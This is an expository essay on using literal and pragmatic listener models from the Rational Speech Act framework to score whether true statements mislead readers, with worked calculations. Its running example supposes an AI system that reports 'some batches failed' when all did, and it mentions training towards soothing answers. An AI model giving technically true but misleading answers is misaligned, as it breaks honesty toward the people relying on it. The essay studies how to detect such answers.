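# Literal and pragmatic listeners as the reference reader for scoring misleading text

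## What does it mean to score a text by what a reader would believe?

A text can leave its reader with a false belief even when every sentence in it is true. Philosophers and linguists have studied how this happens since the 1960s, and anyone judging whether an AI system's answers mislead readers faces the same problem. For example, suppose a factory tests every batch of a product, and every batch fails. A manager asks an AI system that has the full results how the tests went, and it answers, "Some batches failed."

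One way to judge the answer is to check it against the results. "Some" requires at least one, and at least one batch did fail, so the answer is true and passes. The other way is to work out what the manager believes after reading it. If she now thinks that part of the production run is fit to sell, the answer misled her even though it is true.

The second method needs a model of the reader, called the reference reader, whose beliefs after reading are used to score the text. Choosing a different reference reader can change the verdict. Someone who takes "some" in its logical sense learns only that there was at least one failure, and ends up slightly closer to the truth. Someone who wonders why the system wrote "some" when it could have written "all" will suspect that at least one batch passed.

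### Implicature and the cooperative speaker

The step from "some" to "not all" is an implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for something an utterance suggests beyond its literal content. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice imagined someone asking how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hearing that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The answer may imply that the friend is the type to give in to temptation, but the speaker didn't say so. Grice explained such inferences by treating talk as a cooperative effort in which people expect each other to follow the maxims of Quality (be truthful), Quantity (be as informative as the exchange requires), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear and brief). A hearer who assumes that the speaker is following these maxims can infer from the words what the speaker must have had in mind.

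In the factory case, the manager's inference relies on Quantity. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, lays out the standard reasoning for "some", which applies directly here. The system used the weaker word where "all" would have been relevant and more informative. If it had known that all the batches failed, it would have said so. It does know the results, so the manager concludes that not all of them failed. The premise that the system knows the results is easy to overlook. If the manager knew that it had seen only half of them, she could infer little about the rest from "some".

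A reader may infer from "some batches failed" that not all of them did, but the sentence does not assert this, so the answer passes a truth check. "Some batches failed; in fact, all of them did" contains no contradiction. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) illustrates the same property with a sentence about students and an exam. Grice noted that a speaker may break a maxim so openly that the hearer notices and looks for a further meaning, but that one who breaks it quietly is "liable to mislead". The system's answer breaks a maxim quietly, since the manager has no cue that anything is missing.

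### The listeners and speakers, step by step

Rational speech act (RSA) models are probabilistic models of speakers and listeners that quantify this reasoning. Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced the basic version in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. In their example, the speaker may use one word ("blue", "green", "square" or "circle") to pick out one of three objects in view: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) work through the calculations for this example in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*.

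The calculation starts with the literal listener, L0:

L0(s|u) ∝ P(s) · T(u, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world (how many batches failed, or which object the speaker has in mind) and u is the utterance. The prior P(s) is the probability the reader gave to s before reading. T(u, s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side for each state by the total over all states makes the probabilities add up to one. L0 assigns zero probability to states in which u is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If the three objects have equal priors, L0 assigns probability 0.5 to the blue square and 0.5 to the blue circle after reading "blue".

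Next comes the pragmatic speaker, S1, who knows the actual state and has to choose words:

S1(u|s) ∝ exp(α · (log L0(s|u) − C(u)))

The term log L0(s|u) rises with the probability that L0 assigns to the actual state s after hearing u. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, which modellers often tie to its length. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the better option, and the exponential turns the scaled utilities into positive weights. If u is false in s, then L0(s|u) is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and S1 never says u. This speaker is therefore truthful by construction, and also tries to be helpful. Scontras and colleagues point out that truth, informativeness and economy in this formula correspond to the maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner.

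In the example, a speaker who means the blue circle can say "blue" or "circle". L0 assigns the right object a probability of 0.5 after hearing "blue" and 1 after hearing "circle". With α = 1 and no costs, S1 says "circle" two times out of three. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally informative, so S1 uses each half the time.

The pragmatic listener, L1, runs this speaker backwards with Bayes' rule:

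L1(s|u) ∝ P(s) · S1(u|s)

When the word is "blue", L1 weighs each state by the probability that S1 would use that word for it. That probability is one half for the blue square and one third for the blue circle, so L1 assigns 0.6 to the square and 0.4 to the circle. The circle is less likely because a speaker who meant it would probably have said "circle". L1 is a numerical version of the hearer in *Logic and Conversation*, but its inference is graded. Degen stresses that in the classic account an implicature either arises or does not, while L1 only moves some probability away from the stronger alternative.

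Deeper readers come from repeating the same step with L1 in the place of L0:

S2(u|s) ∝ exp(α · (log L1(s|u) − C(u)))

L2(s|u) ∝ P(s) · S2(u|s)

S2 writes for an audience of pragmatic listeners, and L2 interprets the text as the work of such a writer. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, give the general rule that the speaker at level n reasons about the listener at level n − 1, and the listener at level n reasons about the speaker at level n. In the example, L2 hears "blue" and assigns a probability of about 0.64 to the square and 0.36 to the circle, a slightly larger shift in the same direction as L1's. One could continue to L3 and beyond.

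### What the modeller has to supply

Three inputs to these formulas deserve more attention than they usually get, because a score inherits all of them.

α decides how much a reader makes of an omission. When S1 means the blue circle, it says "circle" 2^α times as often as "blue": twice as often at α = 1, but 32 times as often at α = 5. Near zero it picks among the true words almost at random, and an L1 who expects such a speaker learns almost nothing from the choice of word. At high values L1 treats the absence of the better word as strong evidence.

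A reader's prior beliefs can outweigh the implicature. In Degen's example, Alex nearly always finishes a plate of cookies. A listener who knows this and hears that Alex ate "some" of them lowers the probability that he ate them all, but still considers that the most likely outcome. Similarly, a manager who already knew that the production line was broken might read "some batches failed" and still think it most likely that they all did. Models differ on whether the literal listener, L0, should use such background beliefs. Scontras and colleagues give L0 a flat prior by default, and Degen notes that a truly literal listener would have one. For scoring a text, L0 needs the prior of the reader in question, because the score compares that reader's beliefs before and after reading.

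What L1 believes also depends on the alternatives, the other utterances that the reader thinks the speaker could have chosen. In the factory case, if "some" is the only word for every state with at least one failure, L1 has no reason to infer "not all" and believes the same as L0. RSA takes the list of alternatives as given, and Degen says that it is not a theory of where they come from. People find "some" less natural for small sets when number words are also available, and the model predicts this once "two" and "three" are on the list. The implicature survives when "some but not all" is added, even though a speaker who meant that could have said it. The cost term penalizes the longer phrase for being harder to produce, so the listener learns less from its absence.

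The list of alternative utterances is a serious practical problem for real texts. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) note in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* that in many applications the set of possible utterances is infinite, which makes the exact calculation impossible. Anyone who uses L1 to score an AI system's three-paragraph answer has to choose which other answers to count as alternatives, and that choice may determine whether the answer is scored as misleading.

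The basic S1 also knows the true state for certain. In a more general version by Bergen and colleagues, the speaker has made an observation, possibly an uninformative one, and chooses words by their expected usefulness given that observation. This restores the premise about the speaker's knowledge, since the less L1 thinks the speaker has seen, the weaker its inference from "some" to "not all".

### The belief-shift score

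With a reference reader in hand, the score itself is short. Let s* be the actual state and R the chosen reader (L0, L1 or a deeper one):

score = log R(s*|u) − log P(s*)

The score is the log probability that the reader assigns to the true state after reading the text, minus the log probability they assigned to it before. It is positive if the text moved the reader towards the truth and negative if it misled them. If a text halves the reader's probability for the true state, the score is −log 2, or about −0.69 with natural logarithms.

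Suppose the speaker means the blue circle and says "blue", which is true of it. With equal priors and no costs, the formulas give:

| Reader | Probability of the blue circle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before hearing anything | 0.33 | |
| L0 | 0.50 | +0.41 |
| L1, α = 1 | 0.40 | +0.18 |
| L2, α = 1 | 0.36 | +0.09 |
| L1, α = 2 | 0.29 | −0.15 |

At α = 1 every reader gains, because "blue" rules out the green square, though the gain shrinks with depth. At α = 2 the pragmatic listener expects a more exacting speaker, treats the absence of "circle" as stronger evidence against the circle, and ends up worse off than before reading the text. The reader's level is therefore one of several choices that can change the sign of the score, and a report of an L1 score is incomplete without its α.

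The belief-shift score is closely related to S1's utility. Apart from utterance cost, S1 ranks utterances by log L0(s|u). The score also includes log P(s*), but this term is the same for every utterance, so it does not affect the ranking. S1 therefore models a writer who tries to get the highest possible belief-shift score with L0 as the reader. L1 assumes such a writer, so its inferences go wrong when the actual writer had a different aim. Scontras and colleagues derive the same utility from the idea that a speaker wants to bring the listener's beliefs into line with her own. They measure the gap between the two sets of beliefs with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the speaker knows the true state, minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising log L0(s|u).

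They also define a quantity that is easy to confuse with the belief-shift score. It is the probability L1 gives a state minus the probability a listener would give that state from the literal meaning alone, so it measures only what the implicature adds. For the blue circle at α = 1 it is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, while the belief-shift score is positive. The implicature moved the listener away from the truth, but the utterance as a whole still moved the listener toward it. Whether a text misled someone depends on its whole effect, measured from what the reader believed before reading.

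The score does not depend on the writer's intentions. "Some batches failed" would get the same score whether the system meant to hide the scale of the failures, had been trained towards short and soothing answers, or had phrased a database result badly. *Politeness*, a chapter of the web-book that accompanies the introduction by Scontras and colleagues, gives a harmless example in which your date bakes you sugar-free, gluten-free cookies that taste like glued seeds, and you say "They're good." The chapter's speaker gives some weight to informing the listener and the rest to making the listener feel good, and the words can mislead when the second weight is large. A belief-shift score would register the false belief about the cookies but would not distinguish kindness from fraud. Calling a text deceptive requires separate evidence about what produced it.

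The listener in that chapter tries to infer both the quality of the cookies and how the speaker divides those weights, so it no longer assumes that the speaker only wants to inform. A suspicious reader goes further and allows that the speaker may want to mislead. Suspicion is different from depth, since the basic L2 reasons more deeply than L1 but trusts the speaker just as much.

### Where the models come from, and how papers number them

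The idea of communication as a game between a sender and a receiver goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969, and Goodman and Frank trace RSA to his work, to Grice's and to later game theory. Scontras and colleagues credit Anton Benz and Robert van Rooij with proposing the same layered design earlier, in 2007. Bergen and colleagues list related models by Prashant Parikh, Michael Franke, Gerhard Jäger and others. Some of these solve for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side has reason to abandon, while others compute the reasoning one step at a time, as RSA does. The probabilistic choice rule in S1 comes from mathematical psychology, and it made the models easier to fit to experimental data. The 2016 review by Goodman and Frank covers much of the early evidence and the extensions to vagueness, hyperbole and irony.

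The numbering of listeners and speakers varies between papers, so a claim that people or machines behave "like L2" can refer to two different listeners. The labels here (L0, S1, L1, S2, L2) follow Bergen and colleagues. Naszádi and colleagues count speakers and listeners in a single sequence (L0, S1, L2, S3), so their L2 is what most other work calls L1. Goodman and Frank use no numbers for the basic model.

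### Does the literal listener have any business being there?

Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, object to the literal listener at the base of this hierarchy. In their example, Peter offers Mary coffee, and she replies that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Peter assumes that she is following the maxims, recalls that coffee is an energizing drink, and concludes that she is declining. He doesn't need to think about a listener who stops at the literal meaning, and Unger and Buschmeier find it unclear what such a listener could usefully add to the Gricean scheme. They also consider "pragmatic speaker" a misnomer, because in their view someone who plans her words for a purely literal audience is a naive speaker and fits only toy languages like the one with the coloured shapes.

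Their own starting point is relevance theory, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of how hearers work out explicit and implied content together. If Lisa turns down supper by saying "I've eaten", her words explain her refusal only if the hearer understands that she means a proper meal this evening. On this account, hearers never first hold the bare literal meaning and then add to it, so a model of comprehension should not include a literal listener.

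The usual reply is that L0 is a starting point for the calculation and need not describe any person. Degen calls it a "dummy" component that ties the reasoning to word meanings, without claiming that literal listeners exist. Goodman and Frank include it because the speaker and the hearer would otherwise reason about each other forever, and because the model needs a way to include conventional meaning. They also present RSA as a description of what a language user computes, and leave open how the mind does so. It is therefore weak evidence against the model that Peter never consciously consults a literal listener.

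This seems a fair defence of using L0 as a step in computing L1. It is a much weaker defence of scoring texts with L0 directly, because L0 then stands in for the reader, and its proponents do not claim that such readers exist. Experiments are needed to determine whether people read more like L0 or L1.

The point about "I've eaten" also still holds after the reply. The formulas need a value for T(u, s), and if the meaning of the words depends on context, neither L0 nor a plain truth check has a fixed value to use. Bergen and colleagues accept part of this for their own reasons, and in later versions of their model the speaker and the listener work out what the words mean as part of the same inference. "Some batches failed" is an easy case because the standard semantics makes "some" compatible with "all". With an answer such as "the results were mostly fine", a truth checker would first have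 to settle a good deal about what the words mean.

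## How does the verdict change from L0 to L1 to L2?

"Some batches failed" is simple enough to score by hand with each of the readers defined so far. Suppose the manager considers three possible states, in which none, some but not all, or all of the batches failed, and gives each a probability of 1/3 before reading the answer. The AI system can answer "none", "some" or "all" (short for the full sentences), the three answers take equal effort to say, and α = 1. In fact all the batches failed, but the system answers "some".

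### The calculation, level by level

L0 rules out the state in which no batch failed, because "some" is false there, and gives each of the other two states, including "all failed", a probability of 1/2.

L1 has to work out when S1 would say "some". If all the batches failed, S1 can truthfully say "some", after which L0 gives the right state a probability of 1/2, or "all", after which L0 gives it a probability of 1. At α = 1 and without costs, S1 chooses between the words in proportion to these probabilities:

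S1("some" | all failed) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3

If only some of the batches failed, "some" is the only true word and S1 always says it. The two states have equal priors, so L1 weighs 1/3 against 1:

L1(all failed | "some") = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4

S2 goes through the same choice with L1 as its audience. "Some" now leads the listener to the right state with probability 1/4, and "all" still does so with probability 1:

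S2("some" | all failed) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5

L2(all failed | "some") = (1/5) / (1/5 + 1) = 1/6

In the next round S3 says "some" with probability 1/7, and L3 arrives at 1/8. Since the prior was 1/3, each reader's score is the logarithm of three times the probability in the third column:

| Reader | How often the speaker it imagines says "some" when all failed | Probability of "all failed" after reading | Score |
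|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | (imagines no speaker) | 1/2 | +0.41 |
| L1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | −0.29 |
| L2 | 1/5 | 1/6 | −0.69 |
| L3 | 1/7 | 1/8 | −0.98 |

The answer counts as helping the manager if the reference reader is L0, but as misleading her if it is L1. It also counts as misleading under L2 and L3, with greater damage than under L1.

Bergen and colleagues work through nearly the same case, with students passing a test, and derive the general step from one level to the next. If the listener at one level gives "all" a probability of p after hearing "some", the next listener gives it p/(2p + 1), which is always smaller. Starting from 1/2 at L0, the listener at level n gives it 1/(2n + 2). The score keeps falling as n grows and has no lower bound, but each drop is smaller than the one before, so the largest is from L0 to L1. At L10, the probability is 1/22 and the score is −1.99.

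Their classroom example has only two states, "all passed" and "some but not all passed". The listeners' probabilities are the same as in the factory, but L0's score would be zero because "some" is true in both states. L0's +0.41 in the factory comes entirely from learning that the number of failures wasn't zero.

If only some of the batches had failed, "some batches failed" would be the candid answer, and it would score +0.41 with L0, +0.81 with L1 and +0.92 with L2. The candid and misleading answers get the same score with L0 but differ by 1.10 with L1, and anyone checking for misleading wording needs that difference.

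### The prior can move the change of sign

Whether the sign changes between L0 and L1 depends on the manager's prior. Suppose she trusted the production line and gave "none failed" a probability of 0.6 and the other two states 0.2 each. After "some", the readers arrive at the same probabilities as before, because the two remaining states still have equal priors. But those probabilities are now compared with a prior of 0.2, and the scores become +0.92 for L0, +0.22 for L1 and −0.18 for L2. The answer is now misleading under L2 but not under L1. Someone who expected no failures learns a lot from hearing that there were some, and under L1 this gain is larger than the loss from the implicature. If she had been 90% sure that nothing failed, with the rest split evenly, the score would first turn negative at L10.

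With equal priors, deeper levels change only the size of the score, but in general they can also change its sign. Bergen and colleagues found the same pattern across a grid of priors, costs and values of α, which supports the direction of the implicature, away from "all". Their result does not determine the sign of the score, because that also depends on how much the reader learned from the sentence ruling out "none".

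With other sentences, a prior can even reverse the direction of L1's inference. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) considers a couple, Mary and Peter, who nearly always go out together. Someone asks which of several people came to a show and hears "Mary did", which would usually imply that Peter did not come. But in the basic model, a speaker who wants to convey that Mary came alone has a strong reason to say "Mary, but not Peter", because L0 would otherwise assume that Peter was there. A speaker who saw them both can rely on that assumption and leave Peter out, so L1 takes "Mary did" as evidence that Peter came too.

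Suppose the prior probability that Peter came, given that Mary did, is 0.9, and at α = 1 "Mary and Peter" costs 1 and "Mary but not Peter" costs 2. Given "Mary", L1 raises the probability that Peter came to about 0.94. With a prior of 0.5 and the same costs, L1 would lower it to about 0.42. Cremers and colleagues tested people's interpretations and found no such reversal, so an L1 score with a lopsided prior and unequal costs can reflect an inference that human readers don't make. The factory case avoids this problem because "some" is the only word available when some but not all batches failed, so it can never raise the probability of "all".

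### Why L0 never marks down a true sentence

L0's positive score in the factory is an instance of a general result. Cremers and colleagues write the literal listener in a form that makes the proof short. For any state s in which the utterance u is true,

L0(s|u) = P(s) / P(u true)

where P(u true) is the total prior probability of all the states in which u is true. If the sentence is in fact true, the actual state s* is one of them. No probability exceeds 1, and dividing P(s*) by a number no greater than 1 cannot make it smaller. Therefore:

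L0(s*|u) ≥ P(s*)

score = log L0(s*|u) − log P(s*) = −log P(u true) ≥ 0

A true sentence can never lower the probability that L0 gives to the true full state. It leaves that probability unchanged when the reader was already certain that the sentence was true. The last line doesn't depend on the actual state, so L0's score measures only how unexpected the sentence was, which is why "some" scored the same in both versions of the factory.

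A text whose sentences are all true amounts to one long true sentence, so it cannot score below zero either, however its author arranged it and whatever they left out. Scoring the full state with L0 therefore adds nothing to a truth check if the aim is to find true but misleading answers. Some of those answers will score higher than others, but none will score below zero.

One assumption behind these verdicts is that a sentence is either true or false in each state. Scontras and colleagues point out that the same formulas accept graded values between 0 and 1. Suppose "some" fits "some but not all failed" perfectly but fits "all failed" only to degree 0.4. L0 then gives "all failed" a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, and the score is −0.15. Any degree below 0.5 makes the score negative. A literal listener with graded meanings can therefore detect the problem with "some", but only because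 the modeller has built part of what L1 would infer into the word's meaning.

Second, everyone has to agree on the literal meaning. Some linguists hold that the grammar can supply a silent element, similar to "only", so that "some batches failed" can mean "some but not all batches failed". If all the batches failed, the sentence is false on that reading, so it would fail a truth check and L0 would give the actual state a probability of zero. Cremers and colleagues compared nine versions of RSA with what their participants said and understood, and the versions that fitted best included a mechanism of this kind. If such a mechanism also applies to sentences like "some batches failed", part of the difference between L0 and L1 is a disagreement about semantics.

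### A true sentence can lower a true broader claim

The proof covers the full state, and people often ask about something coarser. Suppose a product is unsafe and a reader gives this a probability of 0.5. She then reads that the product passed test A. The sentence is true, but the test is imperfect: 30% of unsafe products pass it, and 90% of safe ones do. L0 updates by Bayes' rule:

P(unsafe | passed A) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15/0.60 = 0.25

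The probability of the true claim has halved, for a score of −0.69. The four full states show why this is compatible with the proof:

| State | Before reading | After reading "it passed test A" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, passes A (the actual state) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Unsafe, fails A | 0.35 | 0 |
| Safe, passes A | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Safe, fails A | 0.05 | 0 |

The actual state necessarily became more likely, and its score is +0.51. The claim "the product is unsafe" covers the first two rows, and the sentence ruled out the more probable one. In general, a true sentence lowers L0's probability for a claim whenever the sentence is more likely to be true if the claim is false than if the claim is true.

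This lets L0 register selective evidence to some extent. Suppose the product also failed test B, which has the same pass rates as test A and is independent of it once the product's safety is fixed. A reader told both results would put the probability that the product is unsafe at 0.70, a score of +0.34. A reader told only the result of test A would put it at 0.25. L0 updates only on the result it is given and infers nothing from the absence of a second one. The score for reporting only test A is negative because the scorer knows that the product is unsafe and has chosen to score that claim.

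The score would still be −0.69 if test A were the only test anyone had run. In that case the writer would have reported all the evidence, and it happened to point the wrong way. A negative L0 score on a broad claim shows that the reader moved away from the truth, but we need separate information about what the writer knew to tell whether selection was the cause.

Broadening the claim doesn't help with "some batches failed". The manager may care whether most of the batches failed, or whether more than a handful did. Each of these claims implies that at least one batch failed, so the proof still applies. L0 divides the claim's probability by P(u true), so the probability cannot fall. L0's score for a sentence depends only on which states the sentence rules out. "Some batches failed" and "at least one batch failed, and possibly all of them did" rule out the same state, so L0 scores them identically.

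A higher-level reader does not fully solve this problem of wording. Bergen and colleagues prove that in the basic model, two utterances that are true in exactly the same states receive the same interpretation at every level, including L1 and L2, even if one is longer and takes more effort to say. Their example is "John can finish the homework" and "John has the ability to finish the homework", where the second tends to suggest that he won't. Bergen and colleagues could explain this difference only with later versions of their model, which also infer word meanings.

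### Depth and α trade off

All the pragmatic scores in the first table assume α = 1. For other values, S1 says "some" when all the batches failed with probability 1/(1 + 2^α), and L1 arrives at:

L1(all failed | "some") = 1 / (2 + 2^α)

L1's probability that every batch failed is 1/4 at α = 1 and 1/6 at α = 2, and L2 also reaches 1/6 at α = 1. So an L1 who expects a more exacting speaker and an L2 who expects a less exacting one believe the same thing after reading "some batches failed", and the sentence scores −0.69 with either reader. At α = 3, L1 agrees with an L4 whose α is 1. If a person reads the sentence and reports a one-in-six chance that every batch failed, we cannot tell from this answer how many levels of reasoning they used. Group averages are also ambiguous, because a mix of L0 and L1 readers can produce values between those of the two types.

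Asking the same question with different priors would not distinguish L1 at α = 2 from L2 at α = 1. At α = 1, L1's probability for "all failed" is the square of L0's, whatever the prior (1/4 when L0's is 1/2). S2 at α = 1 weighs the word "some" by L1's probability, and S1 at α = 2 weighs it by the square of L0's, so the two speakers behave identically, as do the listeners who reason about them. A different set of words can distinguish these listeners. In the game with the coloured shapes, L1 at α = 2 gave the blue circle a probability of 0.29, and L2 at α = 1 gave it 0.36.

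Scontras and colleagues, citing a 2016 analysis by Michael Frank and others, report that depth and α trade off against each other when one fits the model to data, so the data do not identify either. For example, in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) fitted the standard RSA model and a variant of their own to the same responses from an online reference game. In the variant, the speaker also favours words that it uses often overall. Standard RSA did best at depth 1 with α = 0.9, where its correlation with the human responses was 0.98. The variant did best at depth 5 with α = 1.2, where its correlation was 0.97.

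Zaslavsky and colleagues nevertheless reject the common view that α simply trades off against depth. They prove that each round of RSA reasoning increases (or at least does not reduce) the sum of two terms:

H(U|M) + α · E[V]

H(U|M) is the conditional entropy of the speaker's words, which measures how unpredictable the choice of word is once the speaker's meaning is fixed. They treat high entropy as low effort, since choosing words precisely takes more work than choosing them at random. E[V] is the speaker's expected utility, which is how well the listener recovers the intended state on average, minus the cost of the words. On this account, α sets how much being understood matters relative to effort, and depth is the number of steps taken towards the best compromise between the two.

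The factory case shows what this distinction amounts to. With α left free, a listener who gives "all failed" a probability of p is followed by one who gives it 1/(2 + p^(−α)), which produces these probabilities:

| Reader | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| L2 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| L3 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.0007 |
| Limit of endless reasoning | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

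At α = 0.5 the sequence settles at exactly 1/4, so a reader with this α will never be more misled than an L1 with α = 1, however deeply it reasons. When α is at least 1, enough reasoning brings the probability arbitrarily close to zero. Zaslavsky and colleagues identify α = 1 as the critical value in simple games of this type, with equal priors, no costs and as many words as meanings. The two positions can be reconciled. Some combinations of depth and α give the same answer, so a single observation can't distinguish them, but extra depth can't make up for every reduction in α.

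Nobody has a principled way to set α. Scontras and colleagues say that its value has no direct theoretical interpretation, and that trying to convince participants that a speaker is more or less rational may trigger inferences of its own. Most of the models they surveyed used values between 0 and 20, and researchers usually estimate α from responses. Raising α from 1 to 20 lowers the L1 score for "some batches failed" from −0.29 to −12.8. With equal priors, the score is negative for every α above zero, but a ranking of texts by how badly they mislead L1 could depend on the value chosen.

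A blog post titled *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* considers the extreme case of speakers who always choose the best available word. Such a speaker would never say "some" when all the batches failed. L1 would therefore assign that state zero probability, making the score minus infinity, and further levels would not change this.

### Starting from a literal speaker

"First-level listener" is ambiguous even when α is known, because the chain of reasoning can start from a literal speaker instead of a literal listener. A literal speaker picks at random among the true options. *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model* (Yuan, Monroe and colleagues, 2018) contains an example with the same structure as the factory case, in which "blue" applies to two colours and "cyan" to only one. The literal speaker in that example says "blue" for the cyan patch half the time, and the listener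 who reasons about that speaker gives the cyan patch a probability of 1/3 after hearing "blue".

In the factory example, a listener who assumes a literal speaker ends with a probability of 1/3 for "all failed". This equals the manager's prior, so the score is zero. The same sentence is helpful under L0, misleading under L1 as defined earlier, and without effect under this alternative first-level listener. The next two levels give probabilities of 1/5 and 1/7, for scores of −0.51 and −0.85, which fall between the values for L1, L2 and L3.

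*Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* finds that in the game with the shapes, both starting points lead to the same behaviour after a few rounds. The choice between them matters most at shallow depths, where the two chains differ most. The paper also gives a reason to prefer the literal speaker. David Lewis suggested that a language rests on a convention to utter a sentence only under certain conditions, such as "it is raining" only when it is raining. The literal speaker follows that convention and does nothing else.

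### Average scores with a cooperative writer

A more sophisticated reader scores worse in the factory case because that case covers only one answer in one state. Averaged over all three states, with S1 at α = 1 as the writer, the scores are +0.79 for L0, +0.85 for L1, +0.84 for L2 and +0.82 for L3. Even this cooperative writer says "some" a third of the time when every batch failed. L1 does worse than L0 in those cases, but it gains more when the writer says "some" and only some batches failed. L2 scores slightly lower than L1 because it assumes a more careful writer than S1.

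Zaslavsky and colleagues prove a general version of L1's advantage, which is that for any fixed speaker, the listener with the highest expected utility is the one who applies Bayes' rule to that speaker's actual habits. When speaker and listener both reason more deeply, the results are mixed. Yuan and colleagues ran simulations at α = 1 with randomly generated tables of word meanings, 200 for each table size, and up to 50 rounds of reasoning. The listener identified the right state more often with each increase in depth, although most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. Zaslavsky and colleagues later showed that greater depth does not always help. In a game with three meanings and three words, where the words applied to the meanings to varying degrees, expected utility rose with depth at α = 1.2 and fell at α = 0.9.

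## Which kinds of misleading text does each reader catch, miss or wrongly condemn?

"Some batches failed" misleads because the writer did not use a stronger word. Other true answers mislead by leaving an item off a list, by answering a slightly different question, or by not raising the matter at all. Some false sentences, such as "I've told you a million times", mislead nobody. The calculations use α = 1, no costs and even priors unless stated otherwise. Most of the scores are for the claim the reader might get wrong, because scoring the full state with L0 never penalizes a true sentence.

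### Partial lists

A father has bought presents for both of his daughters, Laurel and Nora. His wife asks which daughters he bought presents for, and he answers, "I bought a present for Laurel." Suppose she started with a probability of 1/2 for each present, independently of the other. For L0, the sentence has no bearing on Nora, so the probability that Nora has a present stays at 1/2 and the score for that claim is zero.

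L1 considers what else he could have said. Suppose his options were "Laurel", "Nora", "both" and "neither". If he bought both presents, S1 says "Laurel" a quarter of the time, because "both" gets twice the weight of either name. If he bought only Laurel's, S1 always says "Laurel". L1 therefore lowers the probability that Nora has a present to 1/5, which gives a score of −0.92.

In a similar case from *Truthfully Misleading* (Reboul, 2021), someone asks who came to Mary's birthday and hears "John and Paul", which suggests that Belinda and Samantha stayed away. A speaker who knows that the women also came can defend his answer, because it was true and he can claim that he meant nothing more or that he didn't know about the others.

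Partial lists can score differently from "some" because a full list takes longer to say. A speaker who always picks the best option never says "some" when "all" is true. But Cremers and colleagues point out that even such a speaker may save effort by answering "Laurel" when "Laurel and Nora" would be correct. If the length penalty for the longer answer exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), L1's probability for Nora's present settles at 1/3 as α rises, instead of falling to zero. So L1 catches the partial list, but it infers less from the omission when a full list would have been long.

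### An evasive answer

The best-known evasive answer in this literature comes from the American perjury case Bronston v. United States. Berger (2026) uses it in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* to show how much deception is possible without a lie. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he said no. The examiner then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also held personal accounts in Swiss banks.

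Take two states, one in which he once had a personal account and one in which he never did, and give each a probability of 1/2. "The company did" is true in both, so L0 stays at 1/2 and the score is zero. For L1, suppose first that he could have answered "yes" or "the company did". If he had a personal account, "the company did" leads L0 to the right state with probability 1/2 and "yes" does so with probability 1:

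S1("the company did" | personal account) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3

If he never had a personal account, "yes" is false, so S1 always says "the company did". If he did have one, S1 says it with probability 1/3. L1 therefore gives a personal account a probability of 1/4. The score is −0.69, and a negative score seems right.

But he could also have said "no". That answer is true only if he never had a personal account, and it leads L0 to that state with probability 1. S1 now says "the company did" a third of the time in that state too, and L1 has nothing to choose between them:

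| Answers on the list | S1 says "the company did" if he had an account | S1 says it if he had none | L1's probability of an account | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes", "the company did" | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | −0.69 |
| "yes", "no", "the company did" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

The implicature has disappeared, and neither a higher α nor more levels of reasoning will restore it, because the two states are now symmetric. It would also be hard to argue that nobody had thought of "no", since Bronston had answered the previous question with it.

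### The symmetry problem

Linguists call this the symmetry problem. An implicature arises when the speaker avoids a more informative alternative, but there are usually two such alternatives, and avoiding them supports opposite conclusions. Avoiding "yes" suggests that there was no account, and avoiding "no" suggests that there was one.

"Some" has the same problem. In the factory where every batch failed, the system could have said "all", but if only some of the batches had failed it could have said "some but not all". Bergen and colleagues note that if the second phrase were the only stronger alternative, "some" would imply "all". With the three equally likely states used earlier, and "none" always available, L1's verdict depends on the list as follows:

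| Stronger alternatives to "some" | L1's probability that all failed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "all" | 1/4 | −0.29 |
| "some but not all" | 3/4 | +0.81 |
| both | 1/2 | +0.41 |

When both phrases are on the list and neither has a cost, L1 believes exactly what L0 believes. So the negative score for "some batches failed" came partly from leaving "some but not all" off the list.

### How far the repairs work

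The cost term can repair this by penalising "some but not all" for its length, which moves L1 back towards "not all". Bergen and colleagues favour this solution because it allows any grammatical sentence onto the list of alternatives while giving long ones little weight. In the factory example, however, the score becomes negative only if the extra cost exceeds log 4, or about 1.39. With an extra cost of 1, L1 gives "all failed" a probability of 0.37 and the score is +0.09. With an extra cost of 2, the probability is 0.30 and the score is −0.11. There is no obvious way to determine the right cost of three extra words for a language model.

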